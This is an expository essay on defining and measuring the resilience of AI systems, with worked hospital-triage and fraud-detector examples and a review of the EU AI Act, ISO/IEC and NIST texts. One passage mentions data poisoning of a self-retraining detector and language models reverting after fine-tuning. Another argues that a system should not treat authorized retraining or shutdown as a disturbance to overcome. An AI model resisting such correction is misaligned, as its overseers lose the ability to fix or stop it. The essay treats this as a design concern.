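
The framework's treatment of information is especially useful for AI. A strategy must choose the same control whenever it has the same information. So in the earlier example, when a saboteur's X-rays match those from a new scanner, the hospital's state is not resilient until someone adds outside evidence, such as a scan of a test object.

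The definition's weak point is the phrase "at least one strategy". Some setting of a network's weights would probably work after almost any change of scanner, and loading those weights counts as a strategy even if nobody knows what they are. De Lara rules out strategies that need future information, but not strategies that nobody has found. A resilience claim about a real system should therefore specify the repair procedure its operators will use. De Lara also acknowledges that the framework's generality makes it hard to propose methods for solving particular problems.

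### The set of tolerable degradations

Engineers can also map how much damage a system tolerates. Matei and Zhenirovskyv (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, represent damage by a list of numbers d = (d₁, …, dₙ), each between 0 (no damage) and 1 (complete failure). The *resilience capacity* is

C = {d : every requirement holds under d}.

Its volume serves as a score, and a volume near 1 means that the system tolerates most combinations of damage.

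Their example is a factory with about 110 machines and 40 types of part, where each number is the share of a machine's production rate that it has lost. Even a simplified check of whether the factory can still meet its weekly demand requires solving an optimization problem with nearly 5,000 variables. They trained a classifier to predict the result, choosing points to check near the boundary where its predictions were least certain. After about 2,560 checks, it classified 90% of test cases correctly, compared with 71% for a baseline that sampled at random. The simplification can make the map overstate how much damage the factory can withstand, because a level of damage can pass the check even if no workable schedule exists.

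The main strength of this account is that it shows which combinations of damage a system can withstand. Matei and Zhenirovskyv describe the capacity C as the damage from which a system can recover, but their formula doesn't involve time. The formula includes in C only damage under which the requirements still hold, which is closer to tolerance than recovery. One remedy is to change the requirement so that C contains every combination of damage d from which the system returns to acceptable performance by a deadline.

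Their method also skips many checks by assuming that if a system works at one level of damage, it works at every lower level. This assumption holds in the factory but can fail in a learning system. For example, a drift detector can miss a small drop in brightness but catch a large one. Two faults can also cancel each other out. With the new scanner, an urgent patient's reading falls to 40 and the toy classifier misses her, but if one flipped bit then changes the stored threshold from 50 to 34, the classifier flags her again. An evaluator who assumed that more damage is always worse would mark that combination as a failure without testing it.

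Volume is a poor basis for comparing systems with different numbers of parts. If a system tolerates up to 90% damage on each of ten parts, in any combination, its capacity has a volume of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 110 parts and the same tolerance, the volume is about 0.00001. Using volume also assumes that every combination of damage is equally likely, which is rarely true.

### Recovery as information

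Nisioti, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience—Towards an interdisciplinary definition using information theory*, looked for a definition that would work across eleven disciplines. They define a system's fitness as

F = I(S_t, E_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) − H(S_{t+1} | S_t, E_t).

S_t is the system's state at time t, and E_t is the state of its environment. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. F is how much we learn about the system's next state by knowing its present state and environment. A system is resilient if it keeps F above a threshold despite disturbances.

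This account does not require an equilibrium and applies to cells and economies as well as computers. Applying it to a learning system requires enough data to estimate the probabilities of many states, and drift may change those probabilities before anyone has estimated them.

A more basic problem is that F doesn't measure whether a model's answers are correct. Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays are urgent and a perfect model labels each one urgent or routine. Without seeing an X-ray, we have one bit of uncertainty about the model's answer. Seeing the X-ray removes that uncertainty, so F is one bit. If a fault then swaps the labels, every answer is wrong but just as predictable from the X-ray, so F is still one bit. We therefore still need a performance function that specifies which answers are correct.

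Nisioti and colleagues nonetheless contribute two useful ideas. The first is to separate a system's structure from its function, and to distinguish four types of resilience by which of the two may change. Retraining a network to do its old job with new weights is weak robustness in their terms, because the structure changes while the function stays the same. The second is their index for the strictest type, which drops to zero if fitness ever falls below the threshold, however quickly it returns. This makes sense for a level at which the harm is irreversible but would be too strict for the ordinary level of acceptable service, so a definition of recovery needs both levels.

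*Entropic perspective on AI resilience, data-minimal learning and optimal control* (Horenko, 2025) also uses entropy, but to find the smallest changes to a model's inputs that cause the largest changes in its outputs. This helps to identify a model's weaknesses. It doesn't involve recovery, so it is closer to robustness than to resilience.

### Why the weights are the wrong thing to compare

It may seem natural to say that a network has recovered when its weights are back to their old values. But very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Take a tiny network with two hidden units,

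output = 2·r(x) + 5·r(−x),

where r(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we swap the two units, the network computes the same sum in a different order. Its list of weights changes from (1, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 1, 5, 2), a distance of about 5.1, yet every output stays the same. Now leave the units in place and flip the sign of the first weight. The distance is only 2, but for an input of 3 the output falls from 6 to 0. The smaller change in the weights does all the damage.

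*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general argument for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and σ is a function the network applies to each hidden unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units, and let Pᵀ be the matrix that puts them back. Then

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

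so the reordered network gives the same output for every input. A layer of 100 units has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. With the function r above, we can also double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing anything. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes this as redundancy, since many configurations of weights encode the same function. Engineers can remove some of it by design, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) explains, but even a network with no such duplicates would need new weights once drift had changed the right answers.

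Recovery doesn't require an exact match of functions either. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes require the same output on all possible data, and sometimes only on a subset or a particular distribution. A hospital needs good answers on the X-rays it is likely to see, so the old and new models can disagree on unrelated images, such as photographs of cats.

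Weights are still useful as evidence. If a checksum shows that the stored weights match a trusted copy, and the surrounding software hasn't changed, the network computes the same function as before. But different weights don't show that the function has changed.

### What an average can hide

Judging recovery by function requires choosing which functions to measure. Suppose that of every 100 urgent cases at the hospital, 80 are pneumonia and 20 are collapsed lungs. The old model catches 76 of the pneumonia cases and 19 of the collapsed lungs, for a total of 95. After retraining, it catches all 80 pneumonia cases but only 14 collapsed lungs. The total is 94, still above the required 90, but the share of collapsed lungs it catches has fallen from 95% to 70%.

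Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure it question by question:

F = (number of questions right before training and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

N is the number of questions, and BT is backward transfer, or improvement on old questions. F here is forgetting, not the fitness F above. The change in accuracy is BT − F, so a model can forget 15% of the questions, learn another 15% and show no change in accuracy. Harmon and colleagues write that forgetting one fact does not "average out" by recalling another.

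On multiple-choice tests, some answers that change from right to wrong were only lucky guesses. If the test has k options and accuracy goes from a₁ to a₂, they estimate the share of such flips as

F_chance = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

and subtract it from F. This assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer guesses at random, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. For a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, the estimate is 2%, so raw forgetting of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

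They applied these measures to nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods, on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was uneven but mostly low to moderate, less than much of the earlier literature suggests. Training models to follow instructions caused more forgetting in culture and general knowledge but substantially improved mathematics, and an overall score would have combined these losses and gains.

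Some apparent forgetting may be a failure to retrieve knowledge the model still has. For example, a coding model asked about an American president might give the answer but keep writing code around it, making the answer hard to find. A user who needs the answer has still lost the function, though a better prompt may restore it more easily than retraining.

Testing several tasks doesn't solve the problem if we then average the scores. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares a model's gain on the task it trained for with its average drop on other tasks, and finds that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The average drop is useful for comparing training methods, but as a test of recovery it has the same problem as the hospital example, because a gain on one of the other tasks can cancel a loss on another.

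The acceptable set should therefore have a separate minimum for every function that matters:

A = {y : y₁ ≥ a₁, y₂ ≥ a₂, …, yₙ ≥ aₙ},

where yᵢ is performance on function i and aᵢ is the level required. The hospital could require 90% for urgent cases overall, 85% for each serious condition, and no more than 15% false alarms. Requiring that the model never lose a single correct answer would be too strict, because almost any retraining changes a few borderline cases. A short list of answers that must never change can cover the exceptions.

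### Reduced service and safe stops

A system outside the acceptable set of states may still do useful work, or at least no harm. Treating all states outside that set as equally bad would discourage engineers from designing systems to fail more safely.

| Functional state | What happens in the hospital | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | The model meets every minimum | Acceptable |
| Degraded service | The model passes doubtful X-rays to radiologists and sorts the rest | Allowed until the deadline |
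| Safe stop | The model is off, and radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival | Allowed until the deadline |
| Unsafe failure | The model keeps sorting X-rays but puts many urgent cases last | Never allowed |

Graceful degradation is a controlled move to the second row. *Trustworthy Edge AI* focuses on critical functions, which implies that someone has ranked the functions and decided which can be dropped first. In a network of small devices, the ranking has to allow for machines that have very different capacities and that join and leave as they move or lose their connection. A camera with a failing battery might stop counting visitors but continue to watch for fire.

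One performance score isn't enough to describe a safe stop. When the model is off, it sorts no X-rays, so its sorting score is zero, but patients may still be reasonably safe if radiologists read every X-ray within a few hours. The hospital can therefore define its acceptable level in terms of sorting and its hard floor in terms of safety, such as "no urgent X-ray waits more than four hours". A safe stop then stays above the floor but outside the acceptable set, and the time it lasts counts as recovery time. If that time didn't count, a system could pass every resilience test by switching itself off whenever a problem appeared and never restarting.

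Whether a system can stop safely depends on its job. A delivery robot can usually halt on the pavement, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. When a fraud detector stops, the bank still has to approve or block each payment. Approving them all lets fraud through, while a customer may be unable to buy medicine if the bank blocks everything. "Off" is therefore a safe state only if the bank has another fallback, such as approving small payments and sending large ones to staff.

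### How long a recovery has to last

A model that passes one test on Tuesday and fails again on Wednesday has hardly recovered. De Lara's recovery time requires the system to stay acceptable for the whole remaining time horizon, which no finite record can confirm if that horizon is unlimited. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask for a fixed period instead. They use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. If φ is a requirement such as "the car is in its lane", then resilience is

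R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ.

In words, φ may be false for at most α, and must then stay true for at least β. Chen and colleagues call these two parts *recoverability* and *durability*. They developed the definition because requiring a self-driving car to stay in its lane at every moment is unrealistic when another vehicle may crowd it out. If the requirement is never broken, the recovery time is zero, so the system isn't penalized.

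The formula considers only the first recovery. Suppose α is 10 days and β is 30. A model recovers on day 4, fails on day 5, recovers again on day 9 and then works for months. It does not meet the test, because its first recovery lasted only a day. Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that each record would give one clear recovery time and duration. The rule seems too strict for an AI system whose score varies from one small batch of data to the next, since one lucky batch during a repair could disqualify a good later recovery. We can instead use the earliest recovery that lasts for the full period, which is just as clear. In the example, the recovery time is then nine days.

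Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend this approach from time to space in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measuring both parts in units of distance. This might suit AI spread across many devices, where it matters how far a user is from the nearest working device.

### A working definition

The definition below is a synthesis of these accounts, not an established standard.

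> An AI system is resilient to a stated class of disturbances if, for each disturbance in the class, there is at least a stated probability that the system keeps its performance above a hard floor, returns to the acceptable set within time T, stays there for a stated period, and uses no more than a stated budget.

In symbols, let U be the class of disturbances, p the probability, h the period and C the budget. Measure time from the start of the disturbance, and let τ be the earliest time from which the system stays in the acceptable set for at least h. (If the system never leaves the set during that period, τ is zero.) The definition requires, for every u in U,

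Pr[performance stays above the floor until τ + h, and τ ≤ T, and cost ≤ C] ≥ p.

The class of disturbances serves the same purpose as Matei and Zhenirovskyv's map of damage, but it can include drift and attacks as well as worn machines. The return and the required period of service after it come from Chen and colleagues, and the floor resembles the threshold in Nisioti and colleagues' index. The probability and the budget come from De Lara's framework, which allows a cost for the whole history of states and controls. *Exploring System Resiliency and Supporting Design Methods* (2020) quotes a definition that closely resembles Haimes's and includes neither a probability nor a required period of service after recovery.

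All the conditions must hold in the same run. If a system stays above the floor in 95% of runs, recovers on time in 95% and keeps within budget in 95%, it might satisfy all three in only 85%, because the failures could occur in different runs.

It also matters that the probability applies to *each* disturbance. Suppose a model always recovers from nine kinds of scanner change and never from a tenth. If the ten are equally common, it recovers from 90% of changes overall, but its probability of recovering from the tenth is zero, and an attacker would always choose that one. A claim that covers only accidents can use an average if it gives the assumed frequencies of the disturbances.

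To fit this definition, the hospital's earlier requirement needs a probability and a period, perhaps 90% and three months. It should also specify how the floor applies while the model is off.

### Two fraud detectors

Two banks use models to detect fraud. Each model gets a performance score between 0 and 1 for every batch of payments. Both models start at 0.95, and both banks require at least 0.85. At batch 20, criminals change their methods.

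Detector A's score falls to 0.65 and stays there until batch 30, when retraining begins to take effect. It then rises linearly to 0.93 at batch 50 and holds. Detector B is frozen, and its score falls to 0.88 and stays there.

| Batch | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 50 and later | 0.93 | 0.88 |

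Between batches 30 and 50, A gains 0.28, or 0.014 per batch. It needs to gain 0.20 to reach 0.85, which takes 0.20/0.014 = 14.3 batches. It therefore returns to the acceptable set at about batch 44.3, after about 24.3 batches outside it. If the bank can check only whole batches, the first acceptable one is batch 45. B never leaves the acceptable set, so its recovery time is zero.

Suppose the definition sets a floor of 0.60, a deadline of 30 batches and a required period of 50 batches, and both detectors stay within budget. Both pass on this disturbance. A fails if the deadline is shortened to 20 batches or the floor is raised to 0.70. B passes either way, even though it repairs nothing and its score never returns to 0.95. A definition that required a return to the original equilibrium would reject B and, strictly speaking, A as well, since A stops at 0.93.

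The result depends heavily on the acceptable level. If the banks require 0.90 instead of 0.85, A takes about 27.9 batches to recover and still meets the 30-batch deadline, but B stays outside the acceptable set permanently. The same happens to B at any requirement above 0.88 and up to 0.93, so a bank that chose its requirement after seeing the curves could make either detector look better.

Resilience also depends on the class of disturbances, U. If a second change of methods took another 0.07 off B's score, the score would fall to 0.81, and nothing inside the system would bring it back up. A might recover again, although its first recovery doesn't guarantee a second. If the banks expect criminals to change their methods twice a year, U should contain pairs of changes, and B's good result on one change is not enough.

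### Resilience of harmful states

A harmful state can also persist and return after a disturbance. If resilience means only persistence and return, it seems to be value-neutral, and defining it as a merit could lead people to praise the wrong systems.

Morr and colleagues compute the same resilience measures for every attractor of a system, whether or not anyone wants it. Their model of predators and prey has two attractors in which the predators die out, and in one of these the prey die out too. As one parameter rises, the state in which both species survive disappears and every starting point leads to extinction, so extinction has high basin stability. Similarly, a fraud detector might keep blocking honest customers from one neighbourhood because each retraining uses its own past decisions as labels. Engineers might correct the bias, only for it to return a month later. Some language models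 also partly revert to earlier behaviour after fine-tuning, which is a problem if the fine-tuning was meant to remove that behaviour.

The acceptable set has to be justified separately, because the working definition measures whether a system returns to that set and can't show that the set was well chosen. Nisioti and colleagues call their approach to resilience "inherently normative" because it involves trading one feature of a system against another. Matei and Zhenirovskyv take their requirements from human stakeholders such as plant managers, safety engineers and operators.

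Stakeholders' requirements are not a sufficient justification, though. A criminal gang has requirements for its software, and a bank's managers may not notice a problem that affects only people they have never met. To justify its requirements for the fraud detector, the bank should consider the customers wrongly blocked as well as the money saved, and set a minimum standard for each group of customers. It should write down the justification and the standards before testing, so that it can't adjust the standards to fit the results.

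This reply means accepting that resilience isn't always good, which seems right. Engineers can still use the mathematics to measure how firmly a harmful pattern persists, and then look for changes that make it easier to remove.

For AI systems, the justification should also cover attempts to correct the system. If the bank's staff retrain a biased detector or switch it off, its performance by the old standard may fall, and under a careless definition, their action would count as a disturbance for the system to overcome. The specification should exclude authorized corrections from disturbances and include stopping when told to among the functions the system must keep.

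## Telling resilience apart from robustness, security and reliability

People often use "robust", "reliable", "fault-tolerant", "secure" and "resilient" interchangeably when they praise an AI system. The terms overlap, but each sets a different condition for the system, so a contract or law that uses the wrong term may require something nobody intended.

### Five properties as conditions

In the table below, U is a class of disturbances, and the acceptable set, floor, deadline and budget are those of the working definition.

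| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Robustness | For every disturbance in U, the system stays in the acceptable set throughout, with at least a stated probability |
| Resilience | For every disturbance in U, the system stays above the floor, returns to the acceptable set by the deadline, remains there for the required period and keeps within budget, with at least a stated probability |
| Reliability | Over a stated period of ordinary use, the probability of no failure is at least a stated figure |
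| Fault tolerance | For every fault on a stated list, the system still delivers its specified service |
| Security | A stated kind of attacker cannot access, change or disclose anything without permission |

Robustness is a special case of resilience under the working definition, because a system that never leaves the acceptable set is resilient if it also stays within budget. A resilient system isn't necessarily robust, since it may leave the set and come back.

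Robustness and resilience describe what happens if a disturbance occurs, while reliability also depends on how often disturbances occur. If they arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and each causes a failure with probability q, the probability of getting through L years without a failure is

R(L) = e^(−λqL).

A model can be far more robust than another and still much less reliable if it encounters disturbances more often. Suppose one model fails at every disturbance but encounters only one every ten years on average. Its chance of a year without failure is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A second model withstands 99 out of 100 disturbances but encounters 100 a year, so its chance is e^(−1), or about 37%.

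A reliability figure also leaves out how long a failure lasts. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* gives the example of a wireless link with 99% reliability, which loses at most one packet of data in 100 but may still lose many packets in a row. Similarly, an AI service that is down for 1% of the year might be down for 14 minutes every day or for more than three and a half days in a row. Most hospitals could cope more easily with the short daily outages.

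*Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (Zhao, Rieger and Zhu, 2022), a chapter on the systems that run power grids and factories, distinguishes fault tolerance from resilience by the events each covers. Fault tolerance mostly covers failures that designers anticipate and that begin inside the system, through fatigue, corrosion or manufacturing flaws. Resilience covers unpredictable events from outside, such as cyberattacks and natural disasters, though the two concepts overlap. Suppose three copies of the hospital's model vote on every X-ray. If a memory fault corrupts one copy, the other two outvote it. But when the new scanner arrives, all three copies make the same mistake, so voting doesn't correct it.

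Security is the odd one out because its condition concerns what people can do to the system, not how well the system performs. (Zhao and colleagues, like most security specialists, also include the availability of information systems. That part of security does overlap with performance.)

### Systems with one property but not another

The two fraud detectors from the previous section show the difference between robustness and recovery. *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems* (Bennis, 2025) describes a way to measure that difference. In signal temporal logic, a requirement's robustness value is positive if the system's record meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Its size is the distance from the borderline. For the requirement "the score never falls below 0.85", the value is the lowest score minus 0.85.

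Detector B, the frozen one, never scored below 0.88, so its robustness value is 0.03. It was narrowly robust to the criminals' new methods, even though it can't repair itself. Detector A fell to 0.65 before retraining brought it back, so its robustness value is −0.20. It was not robust, but it was resilient given a deadline of 30 batches. The robustness value doesn't measure that resilience, because it would still be −0.20 if A had never recovered.

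These labels depend on the level the bank requires. ISO/IEC (2024), in a draft standard on systems resilience, notes that users' requirements for a system may differ between adversity and normal operation. If the bank required only 0.60 while criminals were changing their methods, detector A would count as robust without any change to the model. A supplier who advertises a robust system should therefore say which level it stayed above.

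A secure system can still fail, as the hospital's triage model did. After the new scanner arrived, the model fell short of its target because the meaning of its inputs had changed. Nobody had stolen a password, altered a file or read a patient's record without permission, and a checksum would have confirmed that the weights were unchanged.

A system can also recover quickly after its security has failed. Suppose an attacker uses an engineer's stolen password to raise the toy classifier's threshold from 50 to 70. The classifier then misses urgent patients with readings in the sixties. With the hourly check and saved copy described earlier, staff can restore the threshold in little more than an hour. If the software then re-sorts the affected X-rays, no urgent case waits more than four hours, and the system stays above its hard floor.

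That recovery wouldn't help if the attacker had also copied the patients' records, because the hospital can't undo the disclosure by restoring a threshold. Confidentiality therefore belongs in the hard floor, along with protection against other irreversible losses. A specification that counts the system as recovered from a leak once service resumes leaves patients out of its definition of the system's function.

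### Whether resilience includes robustness

Moskalenko and colleagues treat robustness as one part of resilience, alongside the other four abilities on their list.

The other main position is that robustness and resilience are complements. According to *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, engineers achieve robustness before a system goes into use, by optimizing it for the worst case within a known range or for its average performance over a known distribution. Resilience comes from adapting during use to events the design did not cover. Zhao and colleagues, who call the two "complementary to each other", say that robust design should handle frequent events, such as thermal noise and changes in electrical load, while resilient mechanisms prepare for improbable ones that would take too many resources to withstand.

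This position also fits how Zhao and colleagues measure resilience. They call a control system (T, D)-resilient to an attack if it recovers within time T with a loss of at most D. They explain D as the loss that remains afterwards, and treat the deepest loss along the way as a separate indicator. Detector A settled at its final level 30 batches after the disturbance, 0.02 below where it started, so it was (30, 0.02)-resilient, and would have been even if it had fallen to zero in between.

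In *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of multi-robot systems, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) call a system robust if it withstands bounded disturbances without changing its structure, and resilient if it copes with unmodelled disturbances, typically by transforming itself.

The two criteria, whether anyone foresaw the disturbance and whether the system changes, can give different answers, so some cases are not clearly resilience or robustness. If detector A's bank expected criminals to change their methods and planned the retraining in advance, detector A changed in response to a foreseen disturbance. If nobody expected the new methods, detector B withstood an unforeseen disturbance without changing.

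The two positions also overlap. Bennis calls robustness "a precursor to resilience" and lists resistance, in which a system keeps its state despite external changes, as one of three forms of resilience. Prorok and colleagues note that people often measure robustness by how fast a system returns to equilibrium, which is part of what Holling called engineering resilience. They also count papers in a large engineering database between 2000 and 2021. The annual number with "robust" or "robustness" as keywords roughly tripled to more than 17,000, while the number with "resilient" or "resilience" rose about fifteenfold to more than 2,200. Some of the growth in resilience papers may come from researchers using a new name for the same kind of work.

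The statement that resilience includes robustness is ambiguous. It could mean that a system must be robust to be resilient, in which case detector A is not resilient because it left the acceptable set. It could also mean that robustness is one way of being resilient, in which case every robust system is resilient, including detector B. Moskalenko and colleagues seem to mean the first, with robustness as a matter of degree. Detector A had some robustness, since it fell to 0.65 and not to zero.

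| Claim | Robustness as one part of resilience | Robustness and resilience as complements | Working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector B is resilient to the new methods | No, because it only resists | No, because resisting is robustness | Yes, with a recovery time of zero |
| Detector A is resilient to them | Yes, if it also has the other abilities to a sufficient degree | Yes, if the design did not cover them | Yes, with a deadline of 30 batches |
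| Recovery from a disturbance the designers planned for is evidence of resilience | Yes | Only weakly, because it was foreseen | Yes, for that class of disturbance |
| Making a model more robust makes it more resilient | Yes, other things being equal | Not necessarily, since it may use up money needed for recovery | It can help, if recovery and cost are no worse |

I think the working definition handles these cases best, because it depends on what the system did. Under a strict version of the complementary view, two identical detectors could respond identically to the same event, but only the one whose designers had not foreseen the event would count as resilient.

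The complementary view is still good advice about how to spend money, and a specification can include it by naming two classes of disturbance. The hospital could require its model to be robust to dust and ordinary noise, which means it must keep catching 90 of every 100 urgent cases despite them. It could also require the model to be resilient to a change of scanner, using its earlier requirement, which allows a temporary drop.

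### What the official texts require

The EU's AI Act puts special requirements on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The word "resilience" isn't in its title, but "resilient" appears twice in the requirements adopted in 2024, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

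Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Under the same paragraph, providers may achieve *robustness* through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so "resilient" and "robust" are almost synonyms here. A backup is a means of recovery, but the paragraph makes backups optional and sets no deadline for recovery. "As resilient as possible" describes an effort more than a level of resilience, so it is hard to say when a provider has done enough.

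Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient against" attempts by unauthorized people to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Here "resilient" comes close to meaning "secure". The paragraph also lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. These could well include recovery, but the paragraph requires them only "where appropriate".

Neither paragraph clearly requires a system to recover. If Article 15 applied to the two fraud detectors, B's provider would probably find it easier to show compliance. Paragraph 1 requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and A spent more than 24 batches below the bank's minimum. A's provider could reply that retraining kept its performance consistent over the lifecycle as a whole. The article requires providers to declare accuracy levels but doesn't mention recovery times, so it gives a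 regulator no number to settle the argument.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which would include a triage model that counts as a medical device.

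One transitional rule may directly affect resilience. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider whose older system fails might therefore prefer a small patch to a redesign that would trigger the full requirements. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

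Other parts of EU law are more explicit about recovery. Fraunhofer, the German research organization, quotes an EU definition of resilience for critical entities, which are organizations that provide essential services. The definition includes the ability to "recover from an incident" as well as to prevent, resist and absorb one.

ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines robustness, reliability and resilience separately. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, reliability is consistent intended behaviour and results, and resilience is the ability to recover operational condition quickly after an incident. The standard doesn't specify how quick recovery must be. Its definition of robustness has to be limited to a stated class of disturbances before it can be used, because no system performs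 equally well under all circumstances.

European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 22989 without modification, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Europe's official vocabulary therefore defines resilience as recovery, but under the law a system could arguably be "resilient" without recovering from anything. A provider who writes "resilient" in a compliance document should say which meaning it intends.

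NIST's AI framework groups security with resilience under the heading "secure and resilient", and groups robustness with validity and reliability. It describes security as including resilience, along with measures to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks. This works when the disturbance is an attack, but the hospital's model needed to recover from the change to a new scanner, which a security team wouldn't normally handle. Not all of the framework's descriptions of resilience, compared earlier, require recovery.

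An older NIST catalogue of security controls, quoted in Fraunhofer's *Cyber Resilience*, is clearer. It requires an information system to keep its essential capabilities under stress, even in a degraded state, *and* to recover in a time that suits its mission. These requirements correspond to the floor and the deadline in the working definition. A British definition in the same collection requires recovery only "where harm is caused", which solves the problem of detector B because an unharmed system has nothing to recover from. The ISO/IEC draft has a similar effect because its note on resilience includes the ability to resist *or* quickly recover from a disruptive event.

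### Where the aims conflict

The fastest way for an AI system to recover from drift is to retrain itself automatically on the newest data and deploy the new model immediately. This also lets anyone who can influence the data change the model without breaking in. Even if the bank encrypted every file and guarded every password, a criminal could still influence detector A by making payments designed to distort what it learns.

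Checking the data and the new model before use makes this harder, but it takes time. Detector A recovered after about 24.3 batches, and the deadline was 30. If each batch of checking delays recovery by one batch, the bank has time for five. With six, A would recover after about 30.3 batches and fail the resilience requirement because of a security measure. The bank would then have to extend the deadline, speed up the training or accept weaker checks. It should make that choice when it writes the specification, because there will be strong pressure to skip the checks during an incident.

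Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A fraud detector that labels payments with its own past decisions can retrain within hours because it doesn't have to wait for customers to report fraud, but it may also repeat its mistakes. The requirement could therefore make recovery safer but slower.

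Quick retraining may not restore acceptable service for long either. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, which Zhu also co-wrote, describes a cycle in which defenders train a model to detect malicious software, attackers alter their software until it escapes detection, defenders retrain, and attackers adapt again. The paper treats this cycle as inherent in any defence that learns. The working definition required detector A to give 50 batches of acceptable service after recovering. If criminals find a way around each retrained model within 40 batches, A will fail that condition however fast it retrains.

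Containing an attack can also conflict with keeping a service running. Zhao and colleagues list disconnecting a subsystem as one possible response to a breach, but warn that one subsystem's response can worsen another's performance. If the hospital disconnects its image server to stop an intruder, the triage model stops receiving X-rays. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* describes another dilemma, in which immediately isolating a compromised machine limits the damage but may alert the intruder that they have been detected. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment could show what they are after, but recovery would be slower.

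Backups create a less obvious conflict between resilience and security. Each extra copy of a model and its training data makes recovery more likely but also gives a thief another target. A hospital that keeps three copies of its patients' X-rays in different buildings has to protect all three.

Making a system more robust to some disturbances can make it more fragile to others. Prorok and colleagues cite work by the control theorist John Doyle and his collaborators, who argue that this happens whenever designers try to maximize robustness. In a simple feedback system, reducing errors from disturbances in one range of frequencies increases them in another, so a controller tuned to cancel slow changes may overreact to fast ones. Similarly, well-designed networks tend to survive random failures but can be very fragile under targeted attacks. The feedback result applies to linear systems, so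 it doesn't show that every gain in an AI model's robustness brings a matching loss. But it is a good reason to test a hardened model on disturbances its engineers didn't consider.

Robustness, security and recovery also draw on the same money and staff. The rule of withstanding frequent events and recovering from rare ones makes sense as long as recovery makes up for the loss. Suppose each recovery costs €1,000, and withstanding the disturbance every time costs €50,000 a year. If the disturbance occurs 200 times a year, withstanding it saves €150,000 a year. If it occurs once every five years, recovery costs €200 a year on average, so withstanding it costs €49,800 a year more than recovering.

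The rule does not hold when a rare event would take the system below its hard floor. A fault that makes a radiotherapy machine give a fatal overdose might occur once in fifty years, and engineers might restore the software within an hour. The machine still has to be robust to that fault, because restoring the software would not save the patient.

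## Measuring resilience from performance over time

A resilience curve plots a system's performance before, during and after a disturbance. It comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who wanted to measure how well communities cope with earthquakes, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), as a percentage over time. An earthquake at time t₀ lowers the quality at once, and repairs bring it back to 100% by time t₁. They called the area between the curve and the 100% line the loss of resilience:

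loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁.

Suppose an earthquake cuts a hospital's capacity by 40%, and repairs restore it at a steady rate over ten weeks. Plotted over time, the lost capacity forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-weeks, the same loss as closing the whole hospital for two weeks.

Engineers later named this shape the resilience triangle, then generalized it to a trapezoid with a fall, a period at the bottom and a rise. Real curves can be more complicated, and *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications, allows for recoveries that stall, go backwards or never finish. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve" because the vertical axis usually shows performance, not resilience. The distinction is useful because even a fragile model has a perfect curve if nothing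 disturbs it for a year.

### Indicators for the two fraud detectors

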